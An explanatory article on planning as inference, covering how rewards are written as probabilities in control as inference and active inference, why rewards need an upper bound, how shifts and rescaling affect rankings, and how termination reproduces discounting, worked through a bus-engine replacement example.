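# Writing rewards as probabilities: upper bounds, constant shifts, discounting as termination, and the preferences that survive

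## How can a goal be written as a probability?

Most theories of choice separate probabilities, which describe what a decision maker believes will happen, from rewards or utilities, which describe what it wants to happen. Planning as inference is the usual name for a family of methods that write both as probabilities. One branch, control as inference, comes from reinforcement learning. The modeller attaches an invented event to every step ("this step was optimal") and makes that event more likely where the reward is higher. Another branch, active inference, comes from theoretical neuroscience. The agent has a model of the world in which the outcomes it prefers are also the outcomes it expects.

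Writing a goal as a probability is useful mostly for practical reasons. It turns the problem of acting well into one of inferring which actions probably led to success, so a planner can use the many statistical algorithms for inferring probable causes from evidence. But a reward can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the translation always changes the numbers and may change the planner's choices.

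### A small decision problem

The common setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, a reward for taking an action in a state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. Each period, a manager either keeps or replaces a bus engine, which has low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine gives a reward of 1, and half the time the engine has high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine gives a reward of 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine gives a reward of −0.5 and guarantees low mileage next period.

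A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Problems with no last period usually multiply rewards by a discount factor below 1 for each further period, but this example needs only three undiscounted periods. It compares two policies for an engine that starts with low mileage: never replace it, or replace it if it has reached high mileage by period 2.

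| Trajectory | Chance if never replacing | Chance if replacing | Return | exp(return − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage in all three periods | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.000 |
| High mileage in period 3 only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.449 |
| High mileage from period 2, kept | 0.50 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.202 |
| High mileage in period 2, replaced | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.223 |

The expected return is 2.00 without replacement and 2.05 with it, so replacing is slightly better. The last column matters only for the exponential encoding below.

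### The linear encoding

The simplest translation rescales the reward and reads the result as the chance of a yes/no success:

P(success | s, a) = (R(s, a) − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

For the engine, Rmin is −0.5 and Rmax is 1. Keeping a low-mileage engine then succeeds with probability 1, keeping a high-mileage one succeeds with probability 0.47, and replacing the engine succeeds with probability 0.

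That gives a number for each step but not yet for a policy. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) points out that a return is a sum over steps, whereas the likelihood of a chain of observations is normally a product. In the engine example, suppose the manager had to succeed in all three periods. The probabilities would multiply, and the zero for replacement would reduce the probability of every trajectory that includes a replacement to zero. Never replacing would score 0.476 and replacing 0.367, which reverses the correct ranking.

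Their solution is to observe only one success. Draw a final step T at random, run the process up to T, and record a single binary reward there. The chance of success is then an average over possible final steps:

P(success | π) = Σ P(T) × E[rescaled reward at step T | π]

Like the return, this is a sum over steps. If T is equally likely to be any of the three periods, replacing scores 0.789 and never replacing scores 0.778, which restores the correct order. Toussaint and colleagues put no upper limit on T and give it the prior γ^T(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They prove that, when the binary reward's probability is proportional to the original reward, maximising the probability of success in this mixture of finite processes solves the original discounted problem.

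Writing the goal as a likelihood makes it possible to apply expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden variables (here the states, the actions and T) and adjusting parameters (here the policy). In a plain MDP, one round of its greedy version changes the policy in exactly the same way as one round of policy iteration, a textbook planning method. Inference methods are more useful in more structured problems, where textbook methods struggle.

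### The exponential encoding

The other way past the obstacle is to keep the product and choose probabilities whose product behaves like a sum. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets this out in the form that most later work follows. Every step t carries an optimality variable Oₜ, an invented yes/no variable with

P(Oₜ = yes | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/α)

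The constant α is the temperature, which we set to 1 for now. A probability cannot exceed 1, so every reward must be at most 0. We therefore subtract 1 from each of the engine's rewards, which gives 0, −0.8 and −1.5, with probabilities of optimality of 1, 0.449 and 0.223.

Levine admits that the formula looks arbitrary at first. What recommends it is the result of multiplying along a trajectory τ. With a uniform prior over actions, which contributes only a constant factor, the chance that τ occurs and every step on it is optimal is proportional to

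[p(s₁) Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] × exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) × … × exp(r_T)

= [probability of τ under the dynamics] × exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The likelihoods multiply, so the rewards add in the exponent. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracket is the same for every possible trajectory. The trajectory with the highest return is then the most probable, and each unit of return lost makes a trajectory less probable by a factor of about 2.7.

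With random dynamics, the chance that a policy succeeds at every step is the average of exp(return) over its trajectories. From the table, that is 0.463 for never replacing and 0.474 for replacing, which is again the right order. The exponential encoding adds the rewards within each trajectory and exponentiates the total before averaging across trajectories, whereas the linear encoding averages the rewards themselves.

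*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as points on one scale. It scores a policy by (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)], where λ corresponds to 1/α. At λ = 1 the rewards combine multiplicatively, as in the product above. As λ shrinks towards zero, the score tends to the expected return, in which the rewards add.

### Preferences as a prior over outcomes

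Active inference uses the same exponential but puts it in a different part of the model, with no optimality variable. Instead, the agent's model gives each outcome o a prior probability C(o), which is high for outcomes the agent prefers. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it as

C(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(o′)) over all outcomes o′

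Here β corresponds to 1/α. Taking logarithms gives the log prior preference, log C(o) = βR(o) − log Z, which is the reward scaled by β and shifted by a constant. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, still define preferences as βr plus a constant and describe them as a fixed prior that inference conditions on and never updates.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two frameworks differ mainly in where they put value. Control as inference puts it in a likelihood, the probability of "optimal" given a state and action, while active inference puts it in a prior. The arithmetic differs because a prior has to sum to one across outcomes and a likelihood of optimality does not.

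The engine example has three outcomes: running at low mileage, running at high mileage and being replaced. Their likelihoods of optimality are 1, 0.449 and 0.223. These sum to 1.67 rather than 1 because each is the probability of a "yes" in a different situation, and only the "yes" and "no" probabilities within the same situation must sum to 1. Written as prior preferences with β = 1, the same rewards give 0.598, 0.269 and 0.133, which do sum to 1 and have the same ratios as the likelihoods.

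Adding a fourth outcome that also has a reward of 1 lowers the prior probability of running at low mileage from 0.598 to 0.374, even though the reward for running at low mileage is unchanged and its likelihood of optimality stays at 1. A single log prior preference therefore means little alone, and the information about reward is in the differences between log prior preferences.

How does the prior turn into a decision? Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give the basic identity. Let p be the distribution of outcomes under a policy, u the return and q = exp(u)/Z the corresponding preference distribution. Then

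expected return = −cross-entropy(p, q) + log Z

The cross-entropy is the average surprise, −log q, when outcomes are drawn from p. Since log Z is the same for every policy, maximising expected return is equivalent to minimising this average surprise.

Active inference does not stop at cross-entropy, however. Its agents minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In the fully observed case, Da Costa and colleagues define this as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, from the predicted outcomes to the preferred ones. Written out, the agent maximises

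β × expected return + entropy of the predicted outcomes

up to a constant, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The two engine policies spread their trajectories equally (an entropy of 1.04 each), so replacement still comes out ahead. For large β the reward term dominates: in the limit, the action sequences that minimise expected free energy also maximise expected reward. When the agent cannot see the state directly, a further term penalises ambiguous observations.

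Control as inference and active inference also use different models of the world. According to Millidge and colleagues, control as inference keeps an unbiased model and adds goals from outside it, whereas an active inference agent has a biased model that predicts its preferences will come true.

### Two objectives from one model

The exponential encoding gives a joint distribution over trajectories and success, but it doesn't specify what to compute from that distribution. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues fairly complain that people who write about planning as inference mean different kinds of inference. Two uses of this distribution matter most.

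Conditioning on success means supposing that every optimality variable is "yes" and using Bayes' rule to find which actions probably led there. Levine works backwards from the last step, computing for each state and action the chance that all remaining steps are optimal. With a uniform prior over actions, the posterior probability of an action is proportional to that chance. For example, if keeping a high-mileage engine in the final period is optimal with probability 0.449 and replacing it with probability 0.223, the posterior policy keeps it about 67% of the time. The temperature α controls how random the policy is; at α = 0.1, it keeps the engine 99.9% of the time.

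As a score for a whole policy, conditioning on success gives

α log E_π[exp(return/α)]

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues choose the policy that maximises this expression. Levine's exact posterior differs slightly because it averages over later actions under the prior instead of optimising them. Both treat chance the same way, by exponentiating first and averaging afterwards.

Conditioning on success revises beliefs about the environment as well as beliefs about actions. For example, a manager who never replaces the engine faces a 50% chance of high mileage by period 2. Given success in all three periods, that chance drops to 22%, even though the manager has no influence over wear. Levine describes the result as an agent that assumes some control over the dynamics and therefore seeks risk.

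His correction is the variational objective with fixed dynamics. "Variational" means that one approximates a difficult distribution by the best member of a simpler family. Here the family contains only trajectory distributions that keep the true starting state and the true transitions:

q(τ) = p(s₁) Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

Only the policy π is free to vary. The derivation begins with the log probability of success at every step, rewritten as an average under q:

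log P(all yes) = log E_q[P(τ, all yes) / q(τ)]

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log P(all yes) ≥ E_q[log P(τ, all yes) − log q(τ)]

Now substitute the two products. The starting-state and transition terms appear in both P and q, so they cancel. The prior over actions, if uniform, leaves only a constant. What remains is

E_q[Σ (r(sₜ, aₜ)/α − log π(aₜ | sₜ))] + constant

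The average of −log π is the policy's entropy. Multiplying through by α and dropping the constant gives the objective:

E_π[return] + α × E_π[Σ entropy of π(· | sₜ)]

If the action prior π₀ is not uniform, a penalty of α times the KL divergence from π to π₀ replaces the entropy bonus. As α goes to 0, the extra term vanishes, leaving the ordinary expected return.

The slack in the inequality equals the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior. If the dynamics are deterministic, conditioning on success has no transition probabilities to distort, a suitable policy closes the gap completely, and the two methods agree. With random dynamics they differ by one term in the recursion that computes the value of an action. At α = 1, with s′ for the next state:

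- conditioning on success: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]
- variational objective: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

In both, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions, which is a softened maximum.

With 1 subtracted from each reward, conditioning on success gives a score of −0.77 for never replacing the engine and −0.75 for replacing it. The variational objective gives −1.00 and −0.95, with an entropy term of zero because neither policy randomises. Both methods rank replacing higher, but their values differ because wear is uncertain. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) shows that the two methods assign different action probabilities even in a single choice between two gambles.

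In this example, replacement ranks first on expected return, the linear chance of success, expected free energy and both exponential objectives. This agreement is partly luck, because the two policies are similar, the horizon is fixed at three periods, and the rewards have a known maximum and minimum. Under other conditions the scores may disagree, so the question for each encoding is which rankings of policies it preserves.

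## Why must rewards be capped, and what do shifting and rescaling keep?

The exponential encoding sets the probability that a step is optimal to exp(r/α), which exceeds 1 when the reward r is positive. Under the engine's original rewards, keeping a low-mileage engine has a reward of 1. With α = 1, the probability that this step is optimal would be about 2.72, and the probability that it is not would be 1 − 2.72 = −1.72. Keeping a high-mileage engine, with a reward of 0.2, would give 1.22 and −0.22. Only replacement, with a reward of −0.5, gives valid probabilities, 0.61 and 0.39.

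Levine notes in a footnote that if rewards have an upper bound, subtracting the maximum from all of them gives an exactly equivalent problem in which no reward exceeds 0. This is true when every episode has the same number of steps, but it can fail when the agent's choices change an episode's length.

### Subtracting the maximum

Suppose every episode lasts T steps, and subtract a constant c from every reward. Each trajectory τ then loses the same amount, Tc, from its return G(τ), so

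exp((G(τ) − Tc)/α) = exp(−Tc/α) × exp(G(τ)/α)

Let p(τ) be the probability of the trajectory before conditioning. Its posterior probability, given that every step is optimal, is

p(τ) exp(−Tc/α) exp(G(τ)/α) / Σ p(τ′) exp(−Tc/α) exp(G(τ′)/α)

The factor exp(−Tc/α) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum in the denominator, so it cancels. The posterior over trajectories and the action probabilities that follow from it are therefore unchanged.

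Subtracting c from each of the T rewards lowers every policy's score by Tc, whether the score is α log E[exp(return/α)] or the variational objective. With the engine's original rewards, conditioning on success gives 2.23 for never replacing and 2.25 for replacing. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives the −0.77 and −0.75 of the earlier calculation, and subtracting 2 gives −3.77 and −3.75.

The success probabilities are therefore fairly arbitrary. The two policies succeed with probabilities 0.463 and 0.474 when 1 is subtracted, and 0.0231 and 0.0236 when 2 is subtracted. Only the ratio, 1.023 in both cases, affects the choice.

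We can subtract any constant that is at least as large as every reward, so we don't need to know the exact maximum, or even have one. For example, the rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on have no maximum, but subtracting 1 works. The constant can differ between steps, provided it is the same for all states and actions at a given step. Rewards need no lower bound, because exp(r/α) gets closer to 0 as r falls. If rewards have no upper bound, no constant is large enough, and the exponentials can no longer be read as probabilities.

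### The linear encoding and the standard gamble

The linear encoding needs a lower bound on rewards as well as an upper bound, since a reward below Rmin would give a negative probability of success. But it keeps every ranking by expected reward, whatever the size of the rewards.

The reason is a result about utility from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function u. This function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b for some positive a. Such a transformation preserves preferences because E[au + b] = aE[u] + b, so the lottery with the higher expected value before the transformation also has the higher one afterwards. The linear encoding is the case where a = 1/(Rmax − Rmin) and b = −Rmin/(Rmax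 − Rmin).

The other half is that no other transformation keeps all the rankings. This follows from the standard gamble, a way of measuring utility. A person compares a certain outcome x with a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise, and p is adjusted until the person is indifferent. Any utility function that describes this person must satisfy

u(x) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst)

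Two utility functions that describe the same person must satisfy this equation with the same p for every x, so each is an affine transformation of the other. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, then u(x) = p, a probability that one can find by asking the person.

The linear probability of success is this p. For example, the 0.47 for keeping a high-mileage engine means that a manager who maximises expected reward is indifferent between a certain reward of 0.2 and a lottery with a 47% chance of 1 and a 53% chance of −0.5.

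### Utility nodes

Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, treated rescaled utility as a probability. A belief network is a graph of uncertain quantities and the dependencies between them. An influence diagram adds decisions and a node for the utility of the result. To solve influence diagrams with any algorithm written for belief networks, Cooper turned the utility node into a yes/no variable whose probability of "yes" is the linearly rescaled utility.

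His example has two actions and one hidden fact. The first action is worth 4 if the fact is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is worth −3 if it is true and 7 if it is false. Adding 3 and dividing by 10 turns these values into success probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. On the available evidence, the fact is true with probability 0.62, so the first action succeeds with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.38. Multiplying 0.51 by 10 and subtracting 3 gives 2.1, the first action's expected value on the original scale.

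Cooper computed the chance of success for each action in turn. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, turned the question round. They give all the actions equal prior probability, enter "utility = 1" as if someone had observed it, and ask which action is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | utility = 1) ∝ P(utility = 1 | action) × P(action)

The first factor on the right is the action's expected utility, and the second is the same for every action, so the most probable action is the one with the highest expected utility. With several decisions, the procedure starts with the last and works backward, fixing each decision at its best option.

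Shachter and Peot admit that it may seem surprising to choose by assuming the best possible outcome. Their theorem shows that, with a linear utility node, the most probable action given success is also the one that maximises expected utility. Conditioning on success therefore does not in itself make an agent seek risk, so the risk seeking that Levine describes must come from the exponential.

A later paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams*, credits Cooper with starting this line of research and notes that Shachter and Peot's version applies only when there is a single value node. A sequence of rewards has many value nodes. Toussaint and colleagues avoided this obstacle by rewarding only one randomly chosen final step.

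The choice of floor matters when an algorithm weights options in proportion to their success probabilities instead of just picking the option with the largest. Suppose a safe option always pays 0.7 and a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal chance. With a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0, their success probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. Lowering the floor to −1 changes these to 0.85 and 0.75. The safe option still ranks first, but the ratio between the two probabilities falls from 1.4 to about 1.13.

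In a one-step problem, the exact version of Toussaint and colleagues' algorithm multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success and renormalises. Starting from equal probabilities, it takes 14 rounds to choose the safe option 99% of the time with the first floor, and 37 with the second. Their greedy version chooses the best action immediately, so the floor doesn't affect it.

### Rescaling as a change of temperature

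With the exponential encoding, shifts are free but rescaling is not. Multiplying every reward by k gives

exp(kr/α) = exp(r/(α/k))

so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature. Levine makes the point in reverse: since one can always multiply 1/α into the reward, a separate temperature adds no generality.

The safe option and the gamble show the difference, with α = 1 throughout.

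| Treatment of the rewards | Safe option succeeds | Gamble succeeds | Higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with or without shifting or doubling first | 0.700 | 0.500 | Safe option |
| Exponential, after subtracting 1 | 0.741 | 0.684 | Safe option |
| Exponential, after subtracting 5 | 0.0136 | 0.0125 | Safe option |
| Exponential, after doubling and subtracting 2 | 0.549 | 0.568 | Gamble |

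Doubling the rewards is like counting money in units of 50 cents instead of dollars, so it shouldn't matter to anyone who maximises expected utility. But when we condition on success, the ranking switches once the multiplier passes about 1.8.

The variational objective with fixed dynamics is less sensitive to doubling the rewards. In a one-step problem, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so it picks the safe option 55% of the time before doubling and 60% afterwards. Doubling makes the agent more decisive but keeps its preferences in the same order. As before, its behaviour depends on the units of reward unless someone adjusts α to compensate.

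Active inference has the same free parameter, β. Kandemir and Çelikok complain that the core theory does not specify its value. In the agents they study, β also sets how much reward counts relative to information, so a larger β means the agent gives less weight to learning about its environment.

They prove that their standard active inference and control-as-inference agents both take every action, however bad, with probability at least exp(−βr₀H)/A. A is the number of actions, H is the length of the episode and r₀ is a cap of at least 1 on the value assigned to each step. With two actions, three steps and r₀ = 1, this lower bound is 2.5% at β = 1 and 0.12% at β = 2. It stays above zero for any fixed β, so the agents' total losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

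### Success as beating a random target

The exponential probabilities can be read as real chances, like those in the standard gamble. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996) interpret the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. This interpretation covers both encodings.

To see why, let X be the reward from an option and let T be a random target. Suppose that u(x) is the probability that the target is no higher than x. If the option pays x, it reaches the target with probability u(x), and averaging over the possible payments gives

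P(X ≥ T) = E[u(X)]

The function u must rise from 0 to 1, as the cumulative distribution of a target does. Any bounded, increasing utility function can be rescaled to do this, apart from technicalities about jumps.

The linear encoding corresponds to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere between Rmin and Rmax. The exponential encoding corresponds to a target that lies below the ceiling by a random gap, exponentially distributed with mean α, so most targets are near the ceiling and a few are far below it. On this reading, the ceiling is the highest possible target, and an option whose reward equals it is certain to succeed.

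This also explains why doubling the rewards favoured the gamble. Before doubling, the ceiling was 1 and the average target was 0. The safe option missed the target only 26% of the time, and the gamble reached it 37% of the time even when it paid nothing. Doubling raised the ceiling to 2 but left the average gap at 1, so the average target rose to 1. The safe option, which then paid 1.4, missed this more demanding target 45% of the time, which made it worth taking a chance on the top prize.

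The target, or benchmark, must be independent of the option. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) later characterised standard expected utility as the special case of choosing by benchmark in which the benchmark is independent of the options. A fund manager who must beat a stock index is outside that case, because the index and the fund may rise and fall together.

### When failure counts too

Subtracting the maximum is harmless only because the calculation never uses the probability of a "no". For the manager with a high-mileage engine in the final period, the posterior probability of having kept the engine, given success, is 67% under any permissible ceiling. Given failure, the posterior depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, keeping the engine fails with probability 0.551 and replacing it fails with probability 0.777, so the posterior probability of having replaced it is 59%. With a ceiling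 of 3, the failure probabilities are 0.939 and 0.970, and the posterior is 51%. When the ceiling is very high, both actions almost always fail, so we learn almost nothing from a failure about which action led to it.

Taisuke Kobayashi and his co-workers build learning algorithms for robots that use both success and failure. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, train a robot to stay close to the trajectories inferred from success and away from those inferred from failure. Let V be the value of a state, Q the value of an action taken there, C the largest possible value and τ the temperature. The training weight on an action is its relative probability given success minus its relative probability given failure:

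exp((Q − C)/τ) / exp((V − C)/τ) − [1 − exp((Q − C)/τ)] / [1 − exp((V − C)/τ)]

which simplifies to

[exp((Q − V)/τ) − 1] / [1 − exp((V − C)/τ)]

The ceiling C cancels in the success term but remains in the denominator, and its value is generally unknown. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa multiply the expression by the denominator, which removes C and makes the method usable. But the denominator depends on V, so removing it changes the relative weights of different states. At τ = 1, the original formula would multiply the weight by 1.6 in a state where V is one unit below the ceiling and by 10.5 in a state where V is 0.1 below it.

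Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference*, examine what happens if one keeps the awkward term. Temporal difference learning is a standard method that corrects a value estimate in proportion to the gap between a newer estimate, Q, and the old one, V. Takahashi and colleagues derive a correction proportional to

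(1 − λ)(Q − V) + λ log[(1 − exp(β(V − Rmax))) / (1 − exp(β(Q − Rmax)))]

where λ = 1/(1 + β). Earlier work had discarded the second term by letting β go to infinity, which leaves the standard method. At finite β, the correction depends on how far the values are from the ceiling. For example, let V = 0, Q = 0.5 and β = 1. The correction is 0.49 with a ceiling of 1 and 0.27 with a ceiling of 3, and it approaches 0.25 as the ceiling rises. Near the ceiling, what matters is the ratio of the two distances from it, Rmax − Q and Rmax − V. The title refers to a law of perception with the same form, in which the same change feels smaller against a stronger background.

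Takahashi and colleagues see two problems with using the highest reward seen so far as the upper bound. The estimate may have to change often to keep the probabilities valid, which can make learning unstable, and it will tend to be too low. They instead treat reward and punishment separately, with a modified definition of optimality, so they can compute the extra term without knowing the bounds in advance. In simulations and on a real valve-turning robot, the resulting algorithm learned faster from small rewards and kept punishments lower during training.

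### A sigmoid instead of an exponential

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to use a function that never exceeds 1. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, replaces exp(r) with the logistic sigmoid,

P(O = yes | r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r))

leaving out the discount factor. In terms of random targets, this corresponds to a target that can be arbitrarily high or low.

Piray studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose hidden average payoffs drift over time. The agent sees only noisy rewards, and because the noise is Gaussian, these rewards have no maximum to subtract. However, this was not Piray's main reason for choosing the sigmoid. He accepts that exponentials above 1 are harmless for the inference itself.

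His objection is that the exponential cannot tell drift from noise. Piray proves that exploring an option should become more valuable as its payoff drifts faster, because there is more to learn, and less valuable as its rewards become noisier, because each observation is less informative. Let x be an option's hidden payoff and s the variance of the noise. Averaging the exponential over the noise gives

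E[exp(x + noise)] = exp(x + s/2)

The noise adds a constant to the exponent, and this constant cancels in the posterior just as a subtracted maximum does. The shift invariance that makes the ceiling easy to impose therefore also removes the direct effect of noise. With the sigmoid σ, averaging over noise of variance s gives approximately σ(x/√(1 + πs/8)), so noise flattens the curve. At s = 9, the slope at x = 0 falls to 47% of its noiseless value.

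Piray simulated the two encodings with four options and 200 steps, and compared their regret averaged over 1,000 runs. Regret is the discounted payoff lost by not always choosing the best option.

| Agent | Both drift and noise vary | Mainly noise varies | Mainly drift varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential encoding | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |
| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Sigmoid encoding | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

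The exponential agent does much worse than one that never explores. Piray's explanation is that the agent can't tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, but its large exploration bonus probably contributes too. With his discount factor of 0.95, the bonus is 20 times the variance of the agent's prediction.

With the sigmoid, Piray needs several approximations where the exponential gives exact formulas. The product of sigmoid probabilities along a trajectory also does not depend only on the return. For example, a two-step trajectory with rewards of 2 and −1 has a higher return than one with rewards of 0 and 0, but its chance of success at both steps is 0.237, against 0.25 for the second. If we subtract 5 from every reward, the first trajectory becomes 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the second. So the sigmoid does not require an upper bound on rewards, but a constant shift can change its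 rankings even when every episode has the same length.

### The extra demand on a prior

When the number of outcomes is finite, active inference doesn't require subtracting a constant from the rewards, because dividing by the sum Z cancels any constant added to them and keeps every probability at or below 1.

A prior that must sum to 1 cannot express indifference among infinitely many outcomes. If a robot on an unbounded grid doesn't care which square it ends up on, its prior would have to give every square the same probability. If that probability is positive, the sum is infinite, and if it is zero, the sum is zero. An optimality variable can express this indifference because it can have the same chance of "yes" on every square.

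The modeller could restrict the robot to a large but finite region, which makes every square outside it impossible under the prior. Alternatively, the prior could decrease with distance, but then the robot is no longer indifferent between squares. If each square along a line has half the probability of the one before, the log prior preference falls by 0.69 per square, so the robot prefers to stay near the start.

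The same problem arises whenever infinitely many outcomes have rewards above some fixed level, because each adds at least a fixed positive amount to Z. With infinitely many outcomes, rewards must therefore fall without limit, and fast enough to keep Z finite. If the nth outcome has a reward of −log n, then Z is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … at β = 1, which is infinite. At β = 2 it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. In this case, whether the prior exists depends on how the rewards are scaled.

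## How does a chance of ending the episode reproduce discounting?

The engine example stopped after three periods. If the bus could run forever, both policies would earn an infinite return, and we could not compare them by expected return. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. A process that continues with probability γ at each step gives the same expected return without discounting, so a planner that works with probabilities can treat γ as the probability of continuing. This match holds only for expected return, because conditioning on success averages exponentials of the return, and a random ending changes that average differently than discounting does.

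### The chance of reaching a step

Suppose that after every step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. The first reward, at step 0, is certain. The process reaches the reward at step t only if it continues t times in a row, which has probability γ^t.

Let Aₜ be 1 if the process is still running at step t and 0 if it has stopped. The undiscounted total is then Σ Aₜrₜ, and its expected value is

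E[Σ Aₜrₜ] = Σ E[Aₜ] E[rₜ] = Σ γ^t E[rₜ]

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return. The first equality requires the chance of stopping to be the same in every state and after every action, so that survival is independent of the rewards. It also requires bounded rewards, so that the infinite sum converges.

In the engine example, suppose the bus has a 10% chance of breaking down for good after each period, so γ = 0.9. Starting from low mileage, a manager who replaces the engine whenever it reaches high mileage expects a total reward of 5.34, against 3.45 for one who never replaces it. Replacement lowers reward now and raises it later, so it is worthwhile only if the bus is likely to last. The two policies tie when γ is about 0.61, so the manager should keep the old engine if the chance of a breakdown each period is above about 39%.

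Levine builds the same idea into the transition probabilities. He multiplies every ordinary transition probability by γ and gives the remaining 1 − γ to an absorbing state with a reward of zero, whatever the action. The value of a state under a given policy becomes

V(s) = r + γ E[V(s′)] + (1 − γ) × 0

which is the standard recursion for discounted value. The last term vanishes only because the absorbing state is worth 0.

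### One reward at a random end

Toussaint and colleagues' linear encoding, described earlier, also chooses the final step at random, but it gives only one yes/no reward, at that step. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) states the exact relation between that reward and the discounted return.

Each possible length T is a separate copy of the decision problem, which behaves exactly like the original up to step T. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1,

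P(success | T, π) = E[reward at step T | π]

Averaging over lengths with the prior (1 − γ)γ^T gives

P(success | π) = Σ (1 − γ)γ^T E[reward at step T | π] = (1 − γ)V(π)

The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so maximising the chance of success solves the discounted problem. It also keeps the result a valid probability, because discounted rewards of at most 1 can add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). With the engine's rewards rescaled and γ = 0.9, the probability of success is 0.69 for replacing and 0.56 for never replacing.

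In their longer report, Toussaint and colleagues compare this with a classical interpretation of discounting, in which the agent has a probability 1 − γ of dying after each step. The agent knows its life is finite but not how long it will last, so it must average over all the lives it might have. They liken the single judgment at the end of each life to going to heaven or hell.

This prior fails at γ = 1, because (1 − γ)γ^T is then zero for every T. A uniform prior over all lengths is also impossible, because equal probabilities for infinitely many lengths cannot sum to 1. Toussaint and colleagues therefore give every length below a very large cutoff C the same probability, 1/C. The chance of success is then the undiscounted return over the first C steps, divided by C.

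In *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference*, Baioumy, Lacerda and colleagues (2021) use a flat prior for problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost but cannot know in advance how many steps it will need. They rescale costs instead of rewards, and choose the policy that minimises the probability of a maximal cost. The goal is an absorbing state with no cost, so steps after arrival add nothing when the lowest cost is zero. In practice the calculation still needs a maximum length. They note that with this limit the method is equivalent to truncated policy iteration, which evaluates each policy for a fixed number of rounds before improving it.

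### What the maze experiments showed

Toussaint and Storkey tested their method on a maze of 100 by 100 squares. Walls were traps that ended the attempt in failure, and an action led to a random move 20% of the time. They set γ = 1, updated the policy five times and compared the method with policy iteration and value iteration, another textbook method. They measured computation by counting how often each method looked up a transition probability.

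All three methods agreed on what to do in the squares the agent was likely to visit, but the inference method needed fewer look-ups to reach a good policy because it used the starting square. A forward pass finds the squares the agent can reach from the start, a backward pass finds the squares from which it can reach the goal, and the planner can ignore squares outside the overlap. Toussaint and Storkey warn against overstating the result, since one could add a similar forward pass to the textbook methods. So the experiment supports the equivalence and shows a useful way to prune, but it is weak evidence that inference makes planning faster in general.

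A smaller maze in the longer report had three routes to the goal: a short corridor between traps, a longer path through a narrow doorway, and an even longer safe path. A random walk reached the goal with probability 0.000015, and four rounds of the algorithm raised this to 0.61. Because T is a random variable, the planner could also compute a distribution over the length of successful runs, which had several peaks reflecting the typical lengths of the different routes.

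One forward and one backward pass serve all lengths, but the computation has to stop at some maximum length. Toussaint and Storkey's algorithm stops when the next length adds little to the success probability collected so far. Furmston and Barber (2012), in *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems*, point out that the amount added is the share of the expected return earned at that step, so the rule may do badly when rewards are rare and come in separate bursts. For example, suppose a policy earns 1 at step 3, 100 at step 40 and nothing in between. At γ = 0.9, the later reward provides 67% of the discounted return, but an algorithm that stops during the gap misses it.

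Their alternative continues the forward pass until the distribution over states and actions converges. From then on, the quantities needed to update the policy shrink by a factor of exactly γ at each step, so the geometric series formula gives the sum of all remaining terms without a cutoff.

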